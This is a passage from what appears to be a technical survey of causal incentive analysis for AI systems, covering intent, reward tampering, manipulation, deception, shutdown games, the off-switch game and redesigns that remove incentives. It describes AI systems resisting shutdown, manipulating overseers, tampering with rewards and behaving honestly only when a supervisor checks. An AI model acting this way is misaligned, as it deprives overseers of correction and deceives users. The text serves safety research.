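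A diagram admits an impact incentive on $X$ exactly when the decision has a directed path to $X$ and a directed path to some utility node. The two paths may be separate. (Carey's printed definition restricts $X$ to variables that the decision cannot affect, which must be a slip, since his theorem requires the opposite.)

### Intent

Intent concerns the reason for a choice. Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner proposed a formal definition in 2018, and Carey restates and extends it. Both versions compare the policy the agent chose, $\pi^*$, with a worse alternative, $\pi'$.

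Carey calls the original version additive. The agent intends to influence $X$ if the worse policy would have done at least as well as the chosen one, had it come with the chosen policy's effect on $X$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[\mathcal{U}_{X_{\pi^*}}] \geq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\mathcal{U}].$$

Carey's own version is subtractive. The agent intends to influence $X$ if the chosen policy would have done no better than the alternative, had it lost its effect on $X$:

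$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\mathcal{U}_{X_{\pi'}}] \leq \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[\mathcal{U}].$$

If no single variable meets the condition, a set of variables may meet it together. Under the definitions, the agent intends to influence every variable in such a set, provided the set would no longer meet the condition if any variables were removed.

Both versions have the same graphical criterion as an instrumental control incentive, a directed path from the decision through $X$ to utility. Ward and colleagues were the first to prove it for the additive version. For intent, however, the diagram has to represent how the agent believes the world works, whereas for an incentive it has to represent how the world actually works. A recommender that falsely believes political posts polarise people could intend to polarise them without having an incentive to.

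The next table compares the four concepts on three variables from the recommender's diagram. The third, family arguments, was added to the diagram for this comparison. Influenced opinions affect family arguments, which affect nothing else in the diagram.

| Does the diagram admit… | Original opinions (useful but out of reach) | Influenced opinions (a means to clicks) | Family arguments (a side effect) |
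|---|---|---|---|
| value of control? | yes | yes | no |
| an instrumental control incentive? | no | yes | no |
| intent? | no | yes | no |
| an impact incentive? | no | yes | yes |

### Does an incentive amount to intent?

Although the criteria for incentive and intent match, the verdicts on a particular model may differ. In the original numbers, a political post shown to an unpolarised user gets 0.3, less than the apolitical policy's 0.4, so subtractive intent is present. An apolitical post shown to a polarised user gets 0.2, far below 0.6, so additive intent is absent.

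The two definitions therefore disagree about whether the recommender intends to polarise its users. If the user were going to become polarised anyway, the recommender would still choose the political post, by 0.6 to 0.2, so under the additive definition polarising the user can't be its reason for the choice. But if the user were going to stay unpolarised, it would switch to the apolitical post, by 0.4 to 0.3, so under the subtractive definition it does intend the polarisation. The subtractive definition seems closer to what a safety evaluator wants to know, because the political post is the recommender's better choice only if the user becomes polarised.

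Changing one click probability at a time separates the concepts further:

| Change to the original numbers | Value of control | Instrumental control incentive | Subtractive intent | Additive intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | yes | yes | no |
| political post, unpolarised user: 0.5 | 0 | yes | no | no |
| political post, unpolarised user: 0.8 | 0.2 | yes | no | no |
| apolitical post, polarised user: 0.7 | 0.1 | yes | yes | yes |

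In the second row, polarisation raises clicks from 0.5 to 0.6, but the recommender would show political posts even if they didn't polarise anyone. In the third row, polarisation lowers clicks. The recommender gets 0.6 from showing political posts, but would get 0.8 if it could show them without polarising anyone. An instrumental control incentive is still present, because the definition only requires a nonzero difference in utility. An evaluator who finds one should therefore check whether the influence raises or lowers utility before concluding that the system gains from the harm.

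So an incentive does not imply intent, even when both are formally defined and the agent's beliefs are correct. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reaches the same conclusion for a different reason. A system may never learn to act on an incentive because it has too little data, training or capacity, or because training settles on a policy that is good but not the best. The paper counts a behaviour as intended if observers can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. This definition is meant to separate a deliberate pattern from a one-off accident, such as a manipulative message that a system tries at random while exploring.

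They also report a stricter account by Henry Ashton, a co-author, who draws on criminal law. Under his most basic definition, a system intends a result if it had alternatives, could observe whether the result occurred, foresaw that its action would cause it, and benefited from it. If the recommender could not observe users' opinions, it would not count as intending to polarise them. It might still polarise them reliably, having learned only that political posts are followed by clicks.

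All these accounts are hard to apply to a trained model, because its beliefs and goals can seldom be inspected. Carroll and colleagues suggest testing behaviour instead, since an agent adapts when the consequences of its actions change. If a system changes its behaviour in ways that preserve its influence over a person, it is probably planning for that influence. Later experiments have tried to measure the intentions of language models directly.

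### Tampering with the reward

A system trained by reward may also have reason to influence the process that produces the reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the reward developers intend from the reward the system receives. A program called the implemented reward function calculates the received reward from information about the world, and users may correct this program over time.

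Let $A_1$ be the system's first action, $S_2$ the resulting state of the world, and $\Theta_2$ the settings of the reward function at that point. The system receives $R_2 = R(S_2; \Theta_2)$, so its action can affect the reward in two ways:

$$A_1 \to S_2 \to R_2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to R_2.$$

The developers want the system to earn reward by the first path. Because of the second path, the diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on the reward function.

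Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid in which a system pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its reward at each step is

$$R_t = \theta^{\text{diamond}}_t \times \text{diamonds in the goal area} + \theta^{\text{rock}}_t \times \text{rocks in the goal area}.$$

The developers intend a reward of $+1$ for diamonds and $-1$ for rocks, but the initial settings reward rocks instead. Visiting a user in the grid corrects the settings. The grid also has two tiles that flip the settings whenever the system stands on them. An optimal system uses these tiles to set both rewards to $+1$ and collects all the diamonds and rocks.

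Suppose there are one diamond and two rocks, and the system can push any of them into the goal area. It can earn at most 1 per step with the correct settings, 2 with the initial settings, and 3 after tampering. By the developers' standard, the outcome after tampering is worth $1 - 2 = -1$.

Tampering can target different parts of the process:

| Target | Path | Example |
|---|---|---|
| the reward function | action → reward function → reward | a game-playing system exploits a bug to run its own code and set its score |
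| the feedback that trains or corrects it | action → user's feedback → reward function → reward | an assistant manipulates users into giving it better ratings |
| the information it receives | action → sensor → observation → reward | a self-driving car uses a GPS fault to appear to be at its destination, then stops |

Tampering with information can also deprive the system of information it uses. In another version of the grid, the system can stick pictures of diamonds on its camera lens. The reward function counts them as real diamonds, but the system sees through the same camera and loses sight of whatever the pictures cover. If the reward function has a separate camera, this deterrent disappears because the system can cover that lens without blocking its own view.

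The path test needs some interpretation when the system will act again later. If every path from a variable to the reward passes through the system's own later decisions, the system's only reason to influence that variable is to make it more informative. This may be true of an assistant that learns a user's goals from the user's answers. It then has no reason to bias the answers, but it may have reason to get more of them. Everitt and colleagues warn that a system might forcefully interrogate the user.

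An evaluator can find tampering only if the diagram shows the reward process separately. A tile that changes the reward settings looks like any other tile in the grid, so somebody has to label it and state which influences are legitimate. The test also does not cover systems that exploit a badly designed reward without altering it. For example, if a website counts accidental clicks, a recommender could earn reward by placing posts where people's thumbs tend to land, without changing how the reward is calculated.

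The recommender's influence on opinions may itself be a form of tampering. Everitt and colleagues mention the hypothesis that social media algorithms affect their users' emotions in order to collect more "likes". If the algorithm's task is to provide useful content, and the developers measure usefulness by likes, then affecting emotions to collect likes interferes with the measurement.

Language models trained on human approval raise a similar concern. Carroll and colleagues note that such models often sound authoritative when they are wrong, possibly because confident language wins over the people who rate the answers:

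answer → rater's beliefs → approval

In 2023 they knew of no work that had applied causal influence diagrams to language models.

### From incentive to manipulation

Carroll and colleagues describe manipulation along four dimensions: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. They use the instrumental control incentive as a formal version of the first. They don't consider an incentive sufficient for manipulation, since the system may not act on it. They don't consider it strictly necessary either, since a system with random initial settings could manipulate someone by chance, although this is extremely unlikely.

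A more realistic exception is a language model that has learned to manipulate by imitating text in which people manipulate each other. If its developers train it only to predict a fixed collection of text, its outputs affect nobody during training. Its diagram therefore has no path from output through a reader's beliefs to the training objective, and an incentive check would clear it. Carroll and colleagues argue that this is why evaluators have to examine the training data as well as the objective. They still expect training incentives to cause a significant share of the manipulation that systems learn in practice.

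How far ahead the system optimises also matters. A recommender can't addict someone with one post, but it might with many. If its objective is the sum of clicks over a long period, the diagram contains a path from today's post through tomorrow's opinions to tomorrow's clicks. Carroll and colleagues observed in 2023 that YouTube, Meta and others seemed to be considering moving to long-term objectives, partly to reduce clickbait. The change could remove the incentive to show clickbait but create another manipulative incentive that is harder to detect.

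Short-term objectives aren't a complete safeguard either. If a company repeatedly retrains its recommender and keeps whichever version earns the most over a year, it may end up favouring versions that manipulate users over the long term, even though each version predicts only the next click. An evaluator whose causal diagram included only the recommender's immediate objective would miss the path through the company's selection process.

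Writers disagree about the other dimensions. Carroll and colleagues think covertness is probably necessary for manipulation, because people who know about an attempt to influence them have been persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they don't. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, give guilt trips as a counterexample. It is a good one because the target may see exactly what is happening and still give in. A guilt trip also isn't coercion in the sense that Carroll and colleagues adopt, which requires leaving the target only one acceptable option.

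Intent is more contentious because of its role in law. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman, writing about a European ban on "purposefully" manipulative techniques, favour including intent in the definition of manipulation because this excludes systems that manipulate people only incidentally. Carroll and colleagues see the same advantage but note that there is no agreed way to measure intent in a machine. They also report a definition of manipulation for language systems, by Zachary Kenton and colleagues, that requires a benefit to the system but not intent. Financial regulators also differ, since market manipulation must be intentional in the United States but not in the United Kingdom.

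*Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) argues instead that a court could attribute an incentive or intention to an AI system based on its designers' aims, the product's purpose, the user's aims or the foreseeable effects. The court would then not have to look for beliefs inside the model. This would differ from intent as Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner defined it, since a system could "intend" an effect that its own model of the world does not include. A causal diagram could still serve as evidence if the court relied on foreseeable effects, because a path from posts through opinions to clicks is a good reason to call the effect on opinions foreseeable.

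### Deception

Definitions of deception vary, but Carroll and colleagues find broad agreement that a deceiver intends to make someone believe something the deceiver believes is false. They treat deception as a special case of manipulation, which can also use true statements. For example, someone who wants to stop a friend from boarding a plane could describe real crashes.

An incentive check can identify only one ingredient of deception. Suppose a company trains a sales chatbot to maximise sales, and the chatbot tells a customer that a phone is waterproof:

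message → customer's belief → sale

The diagram is the same whether or not the phone is waterproof, so the evaluator can't use it to tell whether the chatbot is deceiving the customer or informing them. To establish deception, the evaluator would also need to know what the chatbot believes about the phone and whether it sent the message to produce the customer's belief. If no path led from the customer's beliefs to the chatbot's objective, the evaluator could at least rule out an incentive to mislead.

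### Strength and harm

A path shows that a system could gain utility by influencing a variable, but not how much. If an unpolarised user clicked on political posts with probability 0.59 instead of 0.3, polarisation would be worth 0.01 to the recommender instead of 0.3, but the diagram would look the same. Carroll and colleagues note that the practical incentive also depends on how easily the system can influence people. A system whose outputs barely affect anyone may have nothing to gain from trying. Measuring these quantities takes data or experiments.

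The evaluator also has to decide what counts as a separate variable. The recommender's diagram has a node for opinions, but the boundary between a person's beliefs and preferences is unclear, and a trained system may represent people using concepts that match neither. Its planning might then not look like an attempt to change someone's mind, even if it has that effect.

The arrows also don't show whether the influence is harmful. Carroll and colleagues describe a system that chooses the order of mathematics exercises to help students learn. It has an incentive to change what students believe about mathematics, and it has to act on that incentive to be useful. Students may also have asked for this influence. Some researchers have proposed treating all intentional influence as manipulation, but that rule would classify both the tutoring system and the recommender as manipulative.

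To call an influence harmful, the evaluator has to compare the person with how they would have been without it. The person's initial state is a poor standard, because people change anyway and many changes are good, such as learning from the news. Comparing users with how they would have developed without the recommender is more reasonable, but it isn't obvious what they would have done instead. They might have seen random posts, posts in date order or a competitor's recommendations, or they might not have used a platform at all. Those alternatives could also have made some users more polarised.

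Carroll and colleagues suggest asking users directly. A site could ask, for instance, how much time they would like to spend on it next month, and later whether they approve of how they have changed. This would base the judgement on what users say they want. However, a company that profits when users spend more time on its site has a conflict of interest in acting on the answers.

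## Testing whether a system has reason to obey a shutdown instruction

With a shutdown instruction, the evaluator wants the system to have a response incentive, so that every optimal policy changes its decision when the instruction changes. The graphical test can rule out an incentive but can't prove that one exists, so it helps much less here than in tests for discrimination or manipulation, where the evaluator hopes to find no incentive.

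Suppose developers train a chatbot to keep people talking, and it earns 10 points if a conversation continues and 0 if it stops (the figures are illustrative):

request to stop → chatbot's decision → conversation continues → points

Once the decision is known, the request gives no further information about the points. The request is therefore nonrequisite, the diagram rules out a response incentive, and the design fails the check. If the developers add a penalty for continuing after a request, the diagram gains an arrow from the request to the points and allows the incentive. But with a penalty of 8, the chatbot still earns 2 points by ignoring the request, and it has reason to stop only if the penalty exceeds 10. The arrows are the same in both cases, so the evaluator needs functions and numbers to distinguish them.

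A response incentive doesn't ensure that a system will obey a shutdown request, because it means only that the request changes the system's decision in some way. A chatbot that became more charming whenever a user asked it to stop would be responding to the request without obeying it.

### Shutdown games

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, define a family of models for this problem, which Carey's thesis calls shutdown games. Each contains a causal path through five variables, possibly with others in between:

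$$D_1 \to H \to D_2 \to S \to U$$

- $D_1$ is what the system does before any request.
- $H$ is the human overseer's request, with $H = 0$ for "shut down".
- $D_2$ is the system's decision about whether to comply.
- $S$ is whether the system really shuts down, with $S = 0$ if it does.
- $U$ is the overseer's utility, which may differ from the objective the developers train the system on.

A shutdown button can fail in three ways. The system may ignore the request, for example by opening a new chat window. It may influence whether the overseer makes the request. Or it may stop but leave harmful effects behind, such as copies of itself that keep working.

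Carey and Everitt separate the system's decision, $D_2$, from whether it shuts down, $S$, because a system may try to comply and fail. For example, it may have earlier handed work to programs that nobody can stop, and $S = 0$ requires those programs to shut down too. The model also covers an overseer who cuts the system's power, in which case $H$ determines $S$ whatever the system decides.

### Obedience, vigilance and caution

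Three conditions together guarantee that the system does not harm the overseer on average. A policy $\pi$ is *obedient* if a request always leads to shutdown:

$$P^\pi(S = 0 \mid do(H = 0)) = 1.$$

The overseer is *vigilant* if they request shutdown whenever it would be better for them, given what they know:

$$H = 0 \quad \text{whenever} \quad \mathbb{E}^\pi[\,U_{S=0} - U \mid \mathbf{pa}^H\,] > 0.$$

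Here $\mathbf{pa}^H$ is the overseer's information, and $U_{S=0}$ is the utility they would get if the system shut down. A vigilant overseer may also request shutdown when it isn't needed. The system has to ensure that the overseer is vigilant with probability 1.

Finally, the system is *cautious* if shutting it down would not hurt the overseer on average:

$$\mathbb{E}^\pi[U_{S=0}] \geq 0.$$

Carey and Everitt call a policy that meets all three conditions shutdown instructable. They prove that its expected utility for the overseer is at least 0, where 0 is a neutral level. The proof divides the overseer's possible situations into those where shutdown would be better and those where it wouldn't:

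1. If shutdown would be better, a vigilant overseer requests it and an obedient system complies. The overseer's expected utility is then exactly what shutdown gives.
2. In every other situation, the expected utility is at least what shutdown would give, by the definition of those situations.
3. Averaging over all situations gives $\mathbb{E}^\pi[U] \geq \mathbb{E}^\pi[U_{S=0}]$.
4. By caution, the right-hand side is at least 0.

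A small example, again with illustrative figures, shows what each condition contributes. Continuing a conversation is worth +1 to half of the users and −2 to the other half, and each user knows which group they belong to. Stopping is normally worth 0.

| Chatbot's behaviour | Condition that fails | User's expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| leaves users alone and stops when asked | none | 0.5 |
| carries on in a new window when asked to stop | obedience | −0.5 |
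| would stop if asked, but talks unhappy users out of asking | vigilance | −0.5 |
| would stop if asked, but holds the only copy of the user's files, so that stopping costs the user 3 | caution | −0.5 |

In the last case, the chatbot has avoided shutdown by making itself indispensable. An unhappy user loses 2 by keeping it on but would lose 3 by shutting it down, so the user is right not to ask for shutdown.

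The conditions are sufficient for benefit, but a system can benefit its users without meeting them. Carey and Everitt describe a chatbot that tricks each user into requesting the opposite of what is good for them, then does the opposite of what they request. Its users also get 0.5 on average. Carey and Everitt call such a system shutdown aligned, meaning it shuts down whenever it should, whether or not anyone has asked.

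The difference matters if users' values change, because the contrary chatbot would always fail a user who came to care only about being obeyed. Carey and Everitt prove that a system is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it leaves the overseer at least as well off as shutdown would, under every change in the overseer's values and behaviour that doesn't itself undermine vigilance.

The definitions concern behaviour, so an evaluator can apply them without inspecting the system's internals or assuming that it maximises anything. To check incentives, the evaluator would work out the optimal policies for the training objective and see whether all of them meet the three conditions.

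### Methods for making a system comply

If the penalty for ignoring a request to stop is 12, the chatbot will stop when asked. But it then gets a reward of 10 from a user who never asks and 0 from a user who does, so it has reason to prevent requests. *Utility indifference*, which Stuart Armstrong proposed in 2010 and Nate Soares and colleagues developed in 2015, removes this incentive by giving the system a compensating reward when it receives a request.

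Let $R^N$ be the system's normal reward and $R^S$ its reward after a request, which favours stopping. The compensation is

$$f = \mathbb{E}[R^N \mid H = 1] - \mathbb{E}[R^S \mid H = 0].$$

The system's expected total is then

$$P(H{=}1)\,\mathbb{E}[R^N \mid H{=}1] + P(H{=}0)\,\big(\mathbb{E}[R^S \mid H{=}0] + f\big) = \mathbb{E}[R^N \mid H{=}1],$$

which doesn't depend on how likely a request is. For the chatbot, $f$ is 10. It earns 10 if nobody asks it to stop. If somebody does, it earns 10 by stopping and 8 by continuing. (After a request, Carey and Everitt's printed algorithm adds the compensation to $R^N$ instead of $R^S$, which must be a slip, since the system would then have no reason to stop.)

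The drawback is that the system plans its first decision as if nobody will ever ask it to stop. It has no reason to maintain equipment that only a shutdown would use, or to avoid delegating work to programs that nobody can stop. *Causal indifference*, which Jessica Taylor described in 2016, corrects this by making the system prepare for both cases:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}^\pi[R^N \mid do(H = 1)] + \mathbb{E}^\pi[R^S \mid do(H = 0)].$$

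Because the formula sets the shutdown request by intervention, the system gains nothing by influencing the request. But it must still be able to comply if the request comes, so it avoids creating programs that would keep running after it shuts down.

Neither method ensures vigilance. Carey and Everitt give an example in which manipulating the operator raises the system's normal reward but sometimes stops the operator from requesting a shutdown they want. Both kinds of indifferent system manipulate the operator, whose expected utility is then −0.25, worse than if the system had shut down. The system has no instrumental control incentive on the request, but it changes the request as a side effect of increasing its normal reward.

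*Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning* instead makes the human's utility the system's objective, which the system must learn from the human's behaviour. This can fail if the system starts with wrong assumptions. In another of Carey and Everitt's examples, the system manipulates an operator, which distorts what the operator says they want, and then corrects for the distortion it expects. If it expects the wrong distortion, the operator's expected utility is −2/3, compared with +2/3 if the system had left the operator alone and followed instructions.

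Carey and Everitt's own algorithm maximises the normal reward subject to the three conditions. It works by construction if any policy meets them, but vigilance and caution are defined in terms of the human's true utility. If developers could specify that utility, they would have much less need for a shutdown instruction.

| Method | Obedience | Vigilance | Caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility indifference | for requests that actually occur, if the system is still able to comply | assumed | assumed |
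| Causal indifference | yes, if the penalty is large enough and some policy can comply | assumed | assumed |
| Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning | not guaranteed | not guaranteed | not guaranteed |
| Constrained optimisation | required | required | required |

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) makes the more hopeful case for systems that learn human preferences. A robot is considering an action but is uncertain of its value to a human, $U_a$. It can act at once, bypassing the off switch; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or propose the action and let the human decide whether to switch it off.

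Suppose a robot's action is equally likely to be worth +2 or −1, and stopping is worth 0. Acting at once is worth 0.5 on average. If the robot waits, a rational human will allow the action if it is good and stop it if it is bad, so waiting is worth 1 on average. The robot therefore has an incentive of 0.5 to leave its off switch alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a rational human this incentive is never negative, and that it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad, because the human's decision gives the robot useful information about its own objective.

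The result changes if the human makes mistakes. In the same example, if the human makes the wrong choice with probability $q$, waiting is worth $1 - 1.5q$, so the robot does better by bypassing the switch once $q$ exceeds one third. If the robot is 95 per cent sure that the action is good, this threshold falls to about 2.6 per cent. Bypassing the switch may be reasonable, as when a self-driving car ignores a toddler's attempt to switch it off, but a wrongly confident robot would bypass it for the same reason.

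Developers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because such a robot would be bad at choosing useful actions. The game also assumes that the robot can learn about its objective only from the human's use of the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that with other sources of information, a robot might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself.

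Later work relaxes the assumptions about the players. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) allows any robot beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) gives the players different information. According to *The Oversight Game* (2025), this can lead even a system with the right goals to resist shutdown. For instance, a robot may know that an action is safe but expect a less informed human to stop it. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) studies oversight when each side knows something the other doesn't.

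### Learning algorithms that ignore interruptions

Whether a system resists interruption also depends on how it learns. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, study reinforcement learning in which a supervisor can replace the action that the system chose. They compare four algorithms, which make different assumptions about what will happen next:

- Q-learning assumes that the system will take the best available action at the next step.
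- Virtual Sarsa assumes that it will take the action its current policy would choose.
- Empirical Sarsa uses the action that actually occurred, including any change the supervisor made.
- Evolution strategies try out whole policies and favour those that earn the most reward.

The first two algorithms learn as if the supervisor didn't exist. Empirical Sarsa accounts for future interventions but not for one at the current step, so it may avoid places where the supervisor would intervene. Evolution strategies can do this too, and can also produce a policy that gives the supervisor no reason to intervene.

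In the main experiment, the system chooses between doing a task in simulation and doing it in reality, and gets the opposite of its choice 10 per cent of the time. Completing the task honestly earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1 and 3. If the system chooses reality, the supervisor first simulates its policy and, if the policy exploits the flaw, aborts the real task, which earns the system −3.

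Langlois and Everitt ran each algorithm 100 times and got the same policy every time. They also tested the algorithms on two small grid worlds. In one, the system can disable an off switch that might interrupt it. In the other, it can drink whisky, which earns a small reward but makes its later moves erratic. The average rewards below follow from the rules of the first experiment.

| Algorithm | Chooses | In simulation | In reality | Average reward | Disables off switch? | Drinks whisky? |
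|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | reality | cheats | tries to cheat | −2.6 | no | yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | reality | cheats | tries to cheat | −2.6 | no | yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | simulation | cheats | tries to cheat | 0.6 | yes | no |
| Evolution strategies | reality | behaves honestly | cheats | 2.7 | yes | no |

An honest system that chose reality would earn a reward of 1.8. Evolution strategies earned more by learning to behave well only when the supervisor was checking. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa may be preferable despite their low rewards, because they make the flaw in the reward obvious to the supervisor.

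The whisky results show that an algorithm that ignores interruptions also ignores damage to itself when the damage consists of changes to its actions. Developers can sometimes avoid this problem by treating drunkenness as part of the environment and only the off switch as a change to the action.

A system that leaves its off switch alone may still not obey an instruction to stop. The grid world experiments test only whether a system has an incentive to interfere with a working switch, because the supervisor's interruption holds the system still whether or not it cooperates.

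### What the overseer knows

Evaluators can at least test obedience directly. *ShutdownMod* (2026) describes a way to turn recorded runs of AI agents into tests by replaying a task and presenting a shutdown request at different points. Evaluators can then use fresh tasks instead of fixed scenarios, which can leak into a model's training data. The paper also cites 2026 work by Schlatter and colleagues in which some models tampered with a shutdown mechanism to finish a task.

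Vigilance is harder to ensure because it depends on what the overseer knows. An overseer who knows nothing can still be vigilant by always requesting shutdown, but that makes the system useless. Knowing more about what the system will do lets the overseer make fewer unnecessary requests.

A user can also meet the definition while lacking important information. Suppose continuing is equally likely to be worth +2 or −1 to a user, as in the off-switch example, but the chatbot doesn't reveal which. Letting it continue gains the user 0.5 on average, so they count as vigilant even if they never ask it to stop. An informed user would stop the bad conversations and gain 1 on average. The guarantee holds even though the uninformed user is harmed half the time, because it concerns the average outcome.

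The guarantee also allows some manipulation. In Carey and Everitt's example, a system might cure cancer but also manipulate people into giving it more computing power. Letting it continue would still be worthwhile on balance, so a vigilant overseer would not have to stop it.

Carey and Everitt mention several ways to keep an overseer informed: AI advisers could debate a plan's merits, developers could train the system to explain the consequences of its plans, and interpretability tools could help detect lies. They doubt that existing methods will always achieve vigilance with probability 1. Carey writes that researchers still need a theory of how to assure vigilance, and in particular of how to give a system an incentive to tell the overseer everything they need to know.

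More recent work has mostly revised the definition of the problem. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) requires systems to comply with shutdown requests, and not try to prevent them, in specified circumstances. It drops an earlier requirement that systems never cause such requests, because a system about to cause a catastrophe should perhaps encourage people to shut it down. The vigilance condition also allows such encouragement. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) still requires that systems neither prevent nor cause shutdown requests, and treats shutdown as a special case of a game in which a system assists a human.

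Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) restates Carey and Everitt's three conditions for a setting where neither the system nor its overseer sees everything. It argues that benefiting people and being corrigible, or open to correction, are in general logically independent. A system may obey an overseer whose instructions do harm, or do good while resisting correction.

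*Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (2025) proposes that a system's only goal should be its overseer's power to correct it. Much would still depend on the system's judgement. In one of the paper's imagined examples, an agent that is drawing pictures has some thoughts about a bird outside the window and considers reporting them in case they are mistaken. It decides that they are probably sound and that mentioning them might distract its overseer from something more important.

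## Changing a design that fails the check

Every incentive in the preceding tests depends on a path in the diagram, so developers can remove an unwanted incentive by breaking its path. They have four main ways to do this, listed here roughly from cheapest to most expensive:

| Change | What disappears from the diagram | Incentive it can remove | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove an observation | an arrow into the decision | response incentive | less accurate decisions |
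| Change the objective | an arrow into the utility | instrumental control incentive | side effects remain |
| Cut the system's access to a variable | every path from the decision to the variable | instrumental control and impact incentives | useful actions go too |
| Train on a path-specific objective | paths through chosen variables, in the model used for training | instrumental control incentive | needs a causal model, and side effects remain |

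After any change, the evaluator has to redraw the diagram and rerun every test, because closing one path can make another more important. For example, a grade predictor that observes an applicant's knowledge directly gains nothing from an admissions test whose scores partly reflect race. If the developers remove the measure of knowledge, the test score becomes useful, and an optimal predictor may react to race.

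Removing an observation is easy because the developers only have to delete an input. It works for the grade predictor, which can't respond to race once high school is no longer an input. It doesn't stop the recommender from influencing opinions, because that path starts at the decision. With the original numbers, a recommender that knew nothing about its users would still show them all political posts.

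### Changing the recommender's objective

Everitt and colleagues propose to reward the recommender for predicted clicks instead of actual ones. A separately trained model predicts whether the user would click given their original opinions:

posts → predicted clicks ← model of original opinions

The posts still affect the user's opinions, but those opinions no longer affect the reward. In the illustrative numbers, the user starts out unpolarised, so the rewards change as follows:

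| | Old reward (actual clicks) | New reward (predicted clicks) |
|---|---|---|
| Political post | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Apolitical post | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The recommender now shows the apolitical post, and actual clicks fall by a third, from 0.6 to 0.4. The evaluator reruns the tests and finds that the recommender no longer has an instrumental control incentive on influenced opinions. It still has one on predicted clicks, which gives it a reason to pick posts that suit the user.

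The redesign works only if the click model is trained on the right data. If the developers trained it on the site's ordinary records, it would predict 0.6 for political posts, because everyone who saw one became polarised. The recommender would then behave as before, even though the new diagram looks safe. Carey and colleagues suggested training the model on users who had each seen only one post, so that earlier posts could not have changed their opinions. Even that would fail in this example, because a single post polarises the user before the click. The developers would need data on clicks made before users' opinions had time to change.

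They also have to stop the model from learning from the recommender's later effects. If they keep refitting it to new clicks, the path they removed comes back by a longer route:

posts → influenced opinions → clicks → refitted model → predicted clicks

Koen Holtman, who has designed similar agents, doubts that a site could build an accurate model of each user's original opinions from that user's clicks alone. The site would have to pool data from many users, which makes it harder to tell opinions held before seeing a post from those held after. Training on one post per user would avoid this problem but leave much less data, and would probably make the recommendations much worse.

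### Influence without an incentive

Suppose that an unpolarised user would click on a political post with probability 0.45 instead of 0.3. The redesigned recommender gets 0.45 for the political post and 0.4 for the apolitical one, so it shows the political post and polarises the user. It has no incentive to polarise the user, and its reward would be the same if the user's opinion never changed. But the user ends up just as polarised as under the original design.

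The evaluator could have seen this possibility in the new diagram, which has one path from posts to influenced opinions and another from posts to predicted clicks. Because of these paths, the diagram admits an impact incentive on opinions whether the probability is 0.3 or 0.45, so the evaluator needs the numbers to tell which design will polarise people.

Armstrong and Gorman (2021), in *Counterfactual Control Incentives*, argue that the problem is not limited to occasional accidents. In their example, a mobile game picks opponents for new players and is designed to get them to buy expensive items. It can match a player against a stronger opponent who carries a flashy sword, so that the player blames the defeat on not having one. The redesign would instead reward the game for the purchases predicted from the player's original ranking of the items. If the player knew that a cheaper sword was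 just as good, the game would gain nothing by promoting the flashy one.

But the match also teaches the player about the game, and that knowledge still counts towards predicted purchases. Armstrong warns that if a variable like this is correlated with the one the developers want to protect, the system can learn to act as if it were manipulating the protected variable. In reply, one of the redesign's creators agreed that a system with no control incentive on a variable may still influence it as a side effect. The group added "instrumental" to the incentive's name to make this clearer.

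Holtman thinks the redesign is still worth having. He imagines a recommender that chooses a sequence of five posts. A user clicks on each cat post with probability 0.5 and leaves the site otherwise. The user clicks on a first panda post with probability only 0.4, but a user who reads it becomes interested enough in pandas to click on all the later ones. If the user has to click to open each of the five posts, the cat sequence averages about 0.97 clicks and the panda sequence averages 2. An ordinary click-maximiser therefore chooses pandas. The redesigned system leaves out the change in interest, so it calculates about 0.66 clicks for pandas and chooses cats. Holtman prefers to say that the redesign "suppresses" an incentive, since other paths may remain.

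For the mobile game, Holtman suggests treating the player's knowledge the same way as the rankings. Each variable developers treat this way makes the system less able to increase purchases. If they expect to do this for many more variables, he notes, choosing opponents at random would be simpler.

### Cutting access to a variable

Holtman points out that if every post a recommender can choose from changes people's opinions, opinions will change whatever the objective is. Developers can therefore restrict the available posts instead of changing the objective. If they remove political posts from the pool, the recommender in the example can't polarise anyone, even if unpolarised users would click on political posts with probability 0.45. No path then leads from the decision to polarisation, so the design passes both the impact test and the test for instrumental control.

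Cutting access is the strongest of the four changes, but it is often impractical. For a recommender, somebody has to work out which posts polarise people, and users who want political news lose it. Cutting access is more attractive for a reward function, because a system rarely needs to edit the program that scores it, whereas a recommender can hardly do its job without affecting what users think.

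### Delicate state

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, developed a general method for variables that a system must be able to affect but should not use as a means to an end. They call a part of the environment *delicate* if it is both subtle and manipulable. It is subtle if developers would struggle to specify a reward for it, for any of five reasons:

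- no ethical ranking of its values exists, or it would be wrong to write one down, as with political views;
- a ranking exists, but developers can't be trusted to describe it accurately;
- the system could disable the reward, as when the delicate part is the reward function itself;
- the law forbids deliberate influence, as with the market price of an asset;
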